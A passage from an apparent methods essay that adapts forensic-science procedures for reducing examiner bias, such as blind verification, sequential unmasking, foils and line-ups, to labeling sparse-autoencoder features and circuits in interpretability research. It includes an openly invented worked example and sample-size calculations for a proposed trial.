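Evidence for the remaining procedures is also indirect. Quigley-McBride and colleagues write that verifiers who know a colleague's opinion are "naturally biased to agree with it", citing three studies that include the Madrid experiment and a field study of how firearms examiners reviewed one another's casework. This claim is stronger than Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim's results, in which knowing a colleague's conclusion mainly made experts more cautious. The three studies are reasons to try blind verification, but a laboratory would still have to show that it catches more errors.

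For line-ups, Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite studies of novices, trainees and fingerprint experts, and lower the rating for biasing power from 4 to 2. They attribute the lower rating to examiners becoming more conservative. The line-up raises the threshold for declaring a match, which reduces false matches but can also make examiners miss true ones.

Examiners' ordinary inconsistency makes all these effects harder to measure. In a study that Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite, fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10 percent of the time. That is close to the 12.5 percent of decisions that changed in Dror and Charlton's second experiment, although the two studies used different prints.

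### Official recommendations and adoption

In *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), the National Academy of Sciences criticized forensic scientists for doing too little about bias. It recommended research on observer bias, standard procedures to reduce it, and public laboratories independent of police and prosecutors. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology made more specific recommendations in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). It said fingerprint examiners should finish and document their analysis of a latent print before they look at a known one, and separately document anything they add during the comparison. The Council also wanted laboratories to keep irrelevant facts from examiners and to use hidden proficiency tests.

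According to Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on linear examination at least partly because of the Inspector General's findings about circular reasoning in the Mayfield case. Quigley-McBride and colleagues reported in 2022 that a growing number of laboratories used linear sequential unmasking, but few had published accounts of how they did it. The three accounts they cite come from forensic entomology, firearms examination and bloodstain analysis. *Science serving justice*, a paper on forensic science in Africa, mentions a tool that Camilleri and colleagues developed and put into use to manage bias according to risk and remove irrelevant case information.

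Adoption shows that laboratories can fit the procedures into their work, but not that the procedures reduce errors. Adopting them may still make the laboratories' evidence more persuasive. Mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's testimony when they learned that the expert had followed procedures for managing context, according to a study that Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite. They present this as a benefit, and it is one if the procedures work, but otherwise jurors will trust the testimony more for no good reason.

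### Useful information, small laboratories and confident examiners

Withholding information can do harm. In *Re: Letter to the Editor*, a response to Dror and Kukucka, Freeman and Strömmer (2021) discuss the death of George Floyd, whom a police officer killed by kneeling on his neck. The pathologist declined to watch the widely circulated video before the autopsy because it might bias the examination. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a pivotal starting point for an autopsy and that nobody should hide them from the investigator at any stage. They would accept withholding the race of the people involved.

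One proposal is to supplement the expanded method with a test of which facts influence the ruling. The investigator imagines the same events with different people, such as a large Black man kneeling on the neck of a slight, handcuffed white woman, and asks whether the ruling would be the same. If the ruling would change, the people's identities are affecting the judgment.

Dror and Kukucka had already noted that sequential unmasking could impede this kind of investigation, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Delaying information does the most harm when the examiner cannot repeat the examination. A pathologist who hears about pressure on the neck too late may have missed the chance to look for particular injuries, but a fingerprint examiner loses little by seeing the known print an hour later. In DNA work, Krane and colleagues avoid much of the problem by letting the case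 manager choose the tests. For example, the surface a sample came from may determine how the laboratory should extract the DNA.

Context is harder to keep from investigators at crime scenes. Dror and Kukucka want investigators to form a first impression before they receive any context, but the review *Decision-making at the crime scene* finds it unclear how to do this in practice.

A small laboratory may not have anyone to spare as a case manager. Neither the 2008 and 2015 letters nor the 2022 worksheet paper gives a figure for cost or delay, but some procedures need fewer people than others. An examiner who works alone can record her reading of a latent print before she opens the file with the suspect's print. She cannot verify her own work blind, so she would need to exchange cases with another laboratory. If she also receives the police correspondence, she can't avoid learning what is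 in it.

Some examiners see no need to be shielded from context because they trust their own objectivity. According to the crime-scene review, forensic team leaders in the Netherlands admit that it is hard to keep an open mind once someone has called an incident a particular type of crime, but they still rely on investigators to be objective. Oberlader and Verschuere cite strong evidence against relying on willpower. In a meta-analysis of 8,474 participants, inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts even though they had been told to ignore it.

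Jurors lack an examiner's training, so a skeptical examiner could reasonably ask for better evidence about people like her. Her laboratory could get that evidence by adding misleading context to a random half of its hidden test cases and comparing her errors in the two halves.

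## A blinding procedure for features and circuits

Interpretability teams could borrow most of the forensic laboratories' methods: a manager who controls the information, a fixed order for releasing it, unannounced foils and a blind second reading. The procedure here is a proposal. Researchers have used several of its parts, mostly to compare kinds of SAE or to judge the effects of steering, but a limited literature search found no one who had combined them to label features.

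The procedure needs a manager and two labelers. The manager knows the project, selects the features and prepares the material. The labelers, either of which may be a language model, work separately and do not know what the project is about.

### Selecting features and adding foils

Before anyone reads an excerpt, the manager writes down how the team found its candidate features, how many there are, and what result would count as a find. She prepares a packet of excerpts for each candidate, then mixes in other packets that look the same:

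- Sets of random excerpts give the false-alarm rate, which was 33 percent for the BERT annotators.
- Excerpts that lie far along random directions, which often do share a pattern, show whether labelers find features any easier to interpret than arbitrary directions.
- Features from unrelated tasks have real patterns in which the project has no interest. If labelers describe these in terms of deception too, the word probably comes from the labelers.
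- Sets with a planted pattern, such as sentences that all mention a river, show how often a labeler misses something real.

Circuit components from unrelated tasks make less reliable foils. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that disabling the heads and MLPs in one task's circuit harms performance on an unrelated task about as much as disabling the unrelated task's own circuit. A head from another circuit may therefore contribute to the task being studied, and a labeler who finds a role for it may be right. Before using the head as a foil, the manager should check that the model can still do the task without it.

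*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) came close to using foils. Crowd workers described features and rated their interpretability from 0 to 100. Features from two circuits averaged 62.3 and 81.5, while randomly chosen features averaged 52.8. The random features provide a baseline, without which a reader might have taken 62.3 as a sign that the first circuit was unusually clear. They do not provide a false-alarm rate, because random features can also be meaningful.

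### Preparing the packets

Each packet should cover the feature's whole activation range and several datasets. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking machine-written labels, took five excerpts from each of four bands of activation strength, for a total of 20. Taking two excerpts from each of four bands in each of three datasets makes the packet slightly larger, at 24 excerpts. The packet lists the datasets and the sampling method, since both are task-relevant.

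The material given to labelers leaves out the feature's number, its layer, the task, any existing label, the steering results and why the team is interested in the feature. Sets of random excerpts need invented activation strengths and highlighted words, or labelers will immediately recognize that they are random.

Blind raters have worked from packets somewhat like these. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), twelve raters judged 342 features from two language models in random order, without knowing which SAE or layer a feature came from. They wrote an explanation if they found one, and marked the feature as interpretable, uninterpretable or "maybe". Because of a technical fault, they judged one group of features separately and knew which part of the model those came from. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs,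 with examples from the full activation range. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two language models judged synthetic images for 100 random features without knowing which method had produced the images. In all three studies, the raters didn't know which SAE or method they were judging, but none of the studies compared raters who had different information about a feature.

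How the manager hides the information matters. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people judged whether disabling parts of a language model had corrected its answers. Some answers came from a version with the targeted parts disabled and others from a random comparison. One annotator's form did not contain the name of the condition, which made the blinding "a property of the file and not of an instruction". An instruction to ignore something, like the one Li and colleagues gave their agent, works only if the reader can obey it.

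### Recording a label before learning more

For each packet, the labeler records a label or "no pattern", the number of excerpts the label fits, and a confidence from 1 to 5. "No pattern" has to be an acceptable answer, because labelers who must give every packet a label will do so even when they see no pattern.

The labeler also writes a prediction, naming kinds of text that should activate the feature and similar kinds that should not. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) does something like this. It keeps several hypotheses open and tests each one on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. If several hypotheses do about equally well, it reports them all.

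Someone other than the labeler should write the test texts, and a third person can check whether the label is clear enough for people other than its author to use. In a study by He and colleagues, three annotators read two similar texts and a label with its origin removed, then judged which text would activate the feature.

In *DECODE*, Kim and colleagues ask users to find the pattern in the excerpts before reading the machine's explanations, because this helps them notice what the machine missed. But the explanations appear lower on the same screen, where users can easily read them first. Users record only a verdict on the explanations, so nobody can tell afterwards which they saw first. In an earlier stage, where users compare two features, the system places the best-scoring explanation above the excerpts as an "initial interpretive anchor".

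### Releasing the rest

The second labeler gets the same excerpts in a different order and does not see the first label. The manager sends every packet for a second reading, including those in which the first labeler found nothing, so that the request doesn't reveal whether the first labeler found anything. She reports how often the labelers agreed before they discussed anything. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, the two annotators agreed 84 percent of the time on a two-way choice, but only 68 percent on a five-level scale. Labelers will probably agree even less often on free-form labels.

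The manager then releases the remaining information in stages. A labeler may revise the label at each stage, but every earlier version stays on record.

| Stage | The labeler learns | Reason for the position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the predictions came true | Objective, and directly about the feature |
| 2 | The layer | Relevant, and unlikely to suggest a particular label |
| 3 | The steering results | Relevant, but someone has to interpret the text |
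| 4 | The other labeler's label | An opinion about the same evidence |
| 5 | The task and the team's hopes | No bearing on what the excerpts have in common |

Steering results also need blinding, because someone has to judge whether the steered text really changed. For *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), two volunteers scored 180 responses from 0 to 10 without knowing the model, the steering strength or the automatic score. They also marked the passage that supported each score. They differed by three points or more on 17 responses, which then went to one of the study's authors, who was also blinded. An outsider would have been better, but a blinded author is a reasonable second choice.

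The log can follow the example of *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), whose researchers kept the full text of seven versions of their plan and described what changed in each. They disclose that they wrote the sixth version after seeing their first result.

The team should publish the blind label next to the final one. In Oberlader and Verschuere's trial, delaying irrelevant information did not protect judgments people made after seeing everything, and we have no reason to expect it to protect a label revised at stage 5. The team should also report the false-alarm rate beside both labels. With 100 sets of random excerpts, an observed rate of 33 percent would mean a true rate between about 24 and 42 percent.

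### Circuits

The labeler of a circuit component also starts with a packet, but will eventually need to know the task. The first release shows what the component does on general text, the second shows the same measurements on sentences from the task, and the third shows its connections to other components. Finally, the labeler learns what colleagues expect the component to do.

The manager withholds the component's layer and number from the start. For famous circuits, the task sentences alone may unblind the labeler. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude could recite the GPT-2 circuit from its name and one example sentence. A labeler who may know the circuit should record a final blind label based on general text, or the manager should find another labeler.

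The log is especially useful at the third release. In the earlier example about the yen and Tokyo, it would show whether the labeler wrote "Japan" before or after she saw the feature's place in the graph. A label written afterwards could be correct, but it is not independent evidence that the model has a middle step.

People can also judge a circuit's predictions blind. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes circuits in a model that generates images. Annotators saw the prompt, the original image, the altered image and one fixed question, but they were not told which intervention had produced the change. With prompts for a dog, suppressing both the dog features and a feature thought to keep cats from appearing produced a cat in 36.1 percent of images. Suppressing only the dog features produced one in 2.8 percent, and suppressing only the other feature produced none. An annotator who knew the prediction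 might have counted ambiguous images as cats more readily. Three annotators labeled the items in five of the ten experiments and agreed fairly well, but only one person labeled the items in the other five.

### A line-up for circuit labels

Once every component has a label, a blind reader can test whether the labels match their components. Statisticians answer this kind of question with a method that Buja and colleagues introduced in 2009 and named after the police line-up (*Variations of Q-Q Plots*, 2015). The tester hides a chart of the real data among charts in which any pattern is due to chance. In an example from *The Landscape of College-level Data Visualization Courses* (2024), a researcher who suspects that neighboring states have similar values shuffles the values among the states 24 times and places the real map among the 24 shuffled ones. If the real map is no different from the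 others, a reader has only a one in 25 chance of picking it out.

For a circuit, the manager makes 19 copies of the list of labels and shuffles the labels among the components in each. The reader gets the evidence for each component, without the connections, and chooses the list that fits best out of 20. A correct choice has a probability of 5 percent if the labels say nothing about the components. Several readers make the test stronger. As *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) explains, the relevant figure is the probability that at least as many readers would find the real one by chance. If two out of five do,

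1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percent. This treats the readers' choices as independent, which is only roughly true, since they all see the same true list.

The test needs a circuit with enough components to make a lucky guess unlikely. Three components allow only six arrangements of the labels, so a reader could guess the right one with a probability of one in six, while four components allow 24 arrangements. The 84 circuits in Khan and colleagues' benchmark have about two components on average, so most are too small, although their 163 components with known roles would make good planted items. The manager should also shuffle labels only among components of the same type. Otherwise, a phrase such as "attends to the previous word" on an MLP would reveal which list is false. She has to set these rules before the test because, according to *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023),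 a line-up requires testers to specify in advance how they will generate the decoys.

A second version of the line-up leaves out the evidence and shows the labels on the graph. Readers who can still find the true arrangement must be relying on how well the labels make sense together. Accurate labels may make sense together too, so success here does not prove that anything is wrong with them. But if readers succeed with the graph alone and fail with the evidence alone, whoever wrote the labels probably based them on the graph.

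Paulo and colleagues have already done something similar by machine. They randomly assigned labels to the wrong features and found that these labels' scores for predicting steering effects were clearly different from those of properly assigned labels. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of what models say about their own reasoning, goes further by shuffling the labels in its training data and repeating the whole analysis to test whether the method would still produce the same effect. The equivalent for a circuit would be to swap the evidence among the components, give it to a new labeler together with the graph, and see whether the labeler produces an equally tidy explanation.

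The line-up is a coarse test of a label's accuracy. Suppose one component is labeled "lying" and the others concern names, dates and punctuation. Readers would easily find the true list, but they would find it just as easily if the label were "corrections".

### The corrections-or-lying feature

The feature from the ten invented excerpts can go through the whole procedure. All the results below are invented too.

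A safety team has searched an SAE for features related to deception and found 200 candidates. The manager records that number, adds 100 sets of random excerpts and some packets of every other kind, and shuffles everything. The packet for this feature still contains the columnist, the witness and the husband, but it now also includes weaker examples, such as a cook who meant two teaspoons, not two tablespoons.

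The first labeler writes "a speaker takes back an earlier statement", which fits 20 of the 24 excerpts, and gives it a confidence of 4. The second writes "admitting to a falsehood", which fits 15, and gives it a confidence of 3. Neither knows the team's hypothesis, "lying", which the manager wrote down at the start. A fourth person, who has not seen the excerpts, writes 12 texts of each of four kinds. Two of these kinds, innocent corrections and lies never withdrawn, fit some of the three labels but not others.

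| New text | "Takes back a statement" | "Admitting to a falsehood" | "Lying" | Feature active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent corrections | Yes | No | No | 10 of 12 |
| Confessed lies | Yes | Yes | Yes | 11 of 12 |
| Lies never withdrawn | No | No | Yes | 1 of 12 |
| Ordinary statements | No | No | No | 0 of 12 |

The first label predicts these results well, and "lying" fails on exactly the text the team wanted it for. The procedure does not favor innocent labels. If the feature had been active on 11 of the withheld lies and only one correction, "lying" would have predicted the results best, even though neither labeler thought of it.

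The first labeler then learns which layer the feature is in, which doesn't change her label. Next she sees the steering results and keeps the label, because adding the feature's direction makes the model withdraw its own statements. She also keeps it after reading the second labeler's label. At the last stage she learns that the team is looking for deception, and proposes "taking back a deceptive statement" instead. The log lists no new evidence about the feature at that stage, and the new wording doesn't fit the ten innocent corrections. The team publishes "a speaker takes back an earlier statement", along with her proposed revision, the 200 candidates and her false-alarm rate of 31 percent.

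### Leaks, lost knowledge and cost

Excerpts alone can reveal what a project is about. A labeler who reads packet after packet of alibis, confessions and withdrawn testimony will guess that the researchers are interested in dishonesty. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran into this problem when they gave blind labelers pairs of text samples, one steered and one not. In eight of the ten pairs, the labelers described the steered sample as looping or repetitive, so anyone who knew what steering does to text could have told which sample was steered.

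Including packets from unrelated tasks helps because the suspicious ones stand out less. At the end, the manager can ask the labelers to guess what the project was and which packets mattered to it. If they guess well, the labels were not really blind, and this should be stated in the report. Even then, a private guess biases a labeler less than a colleague's request does, because the colleague states the expected answer and the labeler wants to please them.

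Blinded experts can still use their general knowledge, because the procedure hides only the facts of the project. Someone who has read a thousand features from other models may use all of that experience. Blinding does limit their ability to design tests, but in the worked example the manager supplied the team's hypothesis and someone else wrote the texts, so the test used the team's knowledge without revealing it to the labelers.

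The time required is a stronger objection when people do the reading. The participants in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* needed 25 minutes for two features. At that pace, two labelers would need about 6,800 hours between them for the 16,384 features of a small SAE. No team will do this, but labeling every feature is unnecessary. If a safety report relies on 12 features, two labelers can read those and 30 foils in a combined 17 or 18 hours, although 30 foils give only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate.

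In *DECODE*, Kim and colleagues reduce the reading required by having experts judge machine-generated explanations for only a limited number of features. A classifier then extends those judgments to the rest of the 16,384. If the experts' judgments are biased, the classifier will repeat the bias across thousands of features, so blinding the experts is more important with this method.

Blinding a language model costs almost nothing. Leaving the project out of the prompt is free, and adding 100,000 foils would cost $20 at Paulo and colleagues' price of $200 per million labels.

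### Scoring labels in place of blinding

The best argument against blinding is that it may be unnecessary if researchers test every label on text the labeler never saw. A wrong label will fail that test whether it came from bias or a random guess.

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, for example, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two labels for a neuron in an image model, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", both suggested by the photographs that activated it most. They had another model generate new images from each label and measured how often the neuron responded strongly. The rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coats, a clear result that doesn't depend on who proposed each label. Such tests are also cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring labels on 100 excerpts each costs between $588 and $676 per 100,000 features with an open model.

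A team that can do only one of the two should choose the test. But people can't learn much from a score about the choices made before calculating it.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 features by four methods, then repeated the scoring with a new random draw of excerpts from the same text. For three of the four methods, the top ten features from the two draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less. (Two random lists of ten out of 250 share less than half a feature on average.) The mean scores barely changed, so a researcher would have had no warning that the top ten was mostly luck. A researcher who hoped to see a particular feature on the list could draw new excerpts and try again.

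They also chose the hypotheses. The coat hypothesis could beat the beard hypothesis only because both were on the list. Ji and colleagues' method draws its candidates from a fixed vocabulary of concepts, so it can never select a concept missing from that vocabulary. A label's wording can also affect its score. When van der Ben and colleagues rephrased the labels, one common score, based on individual tokens, changed so much from feature to feature that they advise against relying on it alone.

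Researchers also choose the thresholds and measurements. They usually score a circuit by replacing every signal from outside it and checking whether the model still gives the same output. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to test whether the one with the better score also better reproduces the model's answers on new prompts. For a task about comparing years, the circuit that reproduced the answers less well got the better score in 4.4 percent of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4 percent when they were zeros. Both replacements are standard, so a researcher with a favorite circuit could defend using whichever one gives it the better score.

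Blinding the labelers does not control most of these choices either. The manager makes them, and she knows everything.

### Preregistration

Preregistration can constrain the manager's choices. It means fixing the hypotheses, measurements and rule for deciding between outcomes in a dated record before seeing the data. Interpretability researchers have begun to use it.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen fixed the rule for their screen of 50 features in July 2026, before generating the 12,000 texts they would apply it to. The rule flagged only one feature, and did so wrongly, so they tried a different detector and calibrated it on a case they already knew. They report this second analysis as post hoc, and readers can confirm that from the dated rule. For *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), the researchers wrote in advance the claim they would publish for each possible outcome and stored a digital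 fingerprint of the file. The paper reports that all three tests in the first stage failed. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of features in Gemma, presents its result as a preregistered reversal.

These cases are encouraging because the researchers published results they had not hoped for. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) explains that a numerical threshold helps because a claim that misses it has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker claim. But the record has to be convincing. A digital fingerprint shows that a file has not changed, but a reader also needs to know when the researchers made the fingerprint. The date is easier to believe if someone outside the project holds a copy.

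*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because cost no longer discourages people from trying again until they like the answer. Critics have argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Labels are even cheaper, and a researcher could try a hundred prompts on one feature for two cents and publish the best label. The paper therefore recommends that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis.

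Preregistration does not control how a labeler interprets the excerpts. No plan can list in advance everything that 24 excerpts might have in common, and a labeler who hopes to find deception can follow a fixed plan exactly and still judge the witness evasive. A fixed rule can also be a bad one, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's was when it missed the feature that had prompted the screen. The procedure therefore uses preregistration for the manager and blinding for the labelers, who read without knowing what the plan is for.

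### The missing trial

Whether labelers need this protection depends on how much a suggested hypothesis changes what they write. An experiment could measure this fairly directly. Volunteers would read some packets with planted patterns and some made of random excerpts. A computer would randomly assign each volunteer to one of three groups. One group would see no hypothesis, and the other two would see a line above each packet such as "A colleague thinks this feature responds to deception." For packets with planted patterns, the suggestion would be true in one group and false in the other. For random excerpts, it would be unfounded in both.

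The main analysis would compare false alarms on random excerpts in the group given false suggestions and the group given none. Volunteers given true suggestions have learned to trust the colleague, so their false alarms would show whether good advice makes people more open to bad advice. The planted patterns would show how often a false suggestion turns a correct label into a wrong one. Together, the two kinds of packet would show whether a suggestion lowers the threshold for reporting a pattern or makes people worse at recognizing one.

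Suppose the false-alarm rate without a hypothesis is 33 percent, as it was for BERT's annotators, and a false hypothesis raises it to 50 percent. For a test at the 5 percent significance level with an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.33 × 0.67 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 − 0.33)² ≈ 128

independent judgments. A smaller effect is much harder to find. A rise from 33 to 40 percent would take about 740 per group.

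The word "independent" matters here. Ten judgments by one person are not worth as much as ten judgments by ten people, because someone who sees patterns everywhere will see them in most packets, and by reading more packets we mainly learn more about that person. The intraclass correlation, written *ρ*, measures the problem. It is the share of all the variation in the answers that comes from lasting differences between labelers. (van der Ben and colleagues use the same quantity for lasting differences between features.) If each labeler judges *m* sets of random excerpts, the number of judgments has to grow by a factor of

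1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Nobody has measured *ρ* for people who label features. These are the requirements for three possible values if each labeler judges ten sets.

| *ρ* | Judgments per group | Labelers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 13 |
| 0.1 | about 243 | 25 |
| 0.3 | about 474 | 48 |

Giving each labeler more packets cannot make up for having too few labelers. As *m* grows, one labeler's judgments approach the value of 1/*ρ* independent judgments, so at a correlation of 0.1, ten thousand judgments from one person are worth no more than ten independent ones. The same limit applies to a single language model run many times. The runs can show how that model responds to a hypothesis, but they still sample only one labeler.

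Each volunteer's packet should also contain new random excerpts, which are easy to draw. If every volunteer read the same ten random sets, one set that happened to contain four recipes could raise the false-alarm rate for everybody.

For a first trial, it is safer to use separate groups, one that receives suggestions and one that doesn't. Giving each volunteer a suggestion for some packets and none for others would require fewer people, because each person's general readiness to see patterns would cancel out. But a suggestion about one packet may still be on a volunteer's mind during the next, and volunteers who notice that only some packets come with the colleague's opinion may work out what the experiment is about.

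With a correlation of 0.1, each person in three groups of 25 would read ten random sets and ten planted ones. At 12 or 13 minutes per packet, the reading would take about 310 hours in total.
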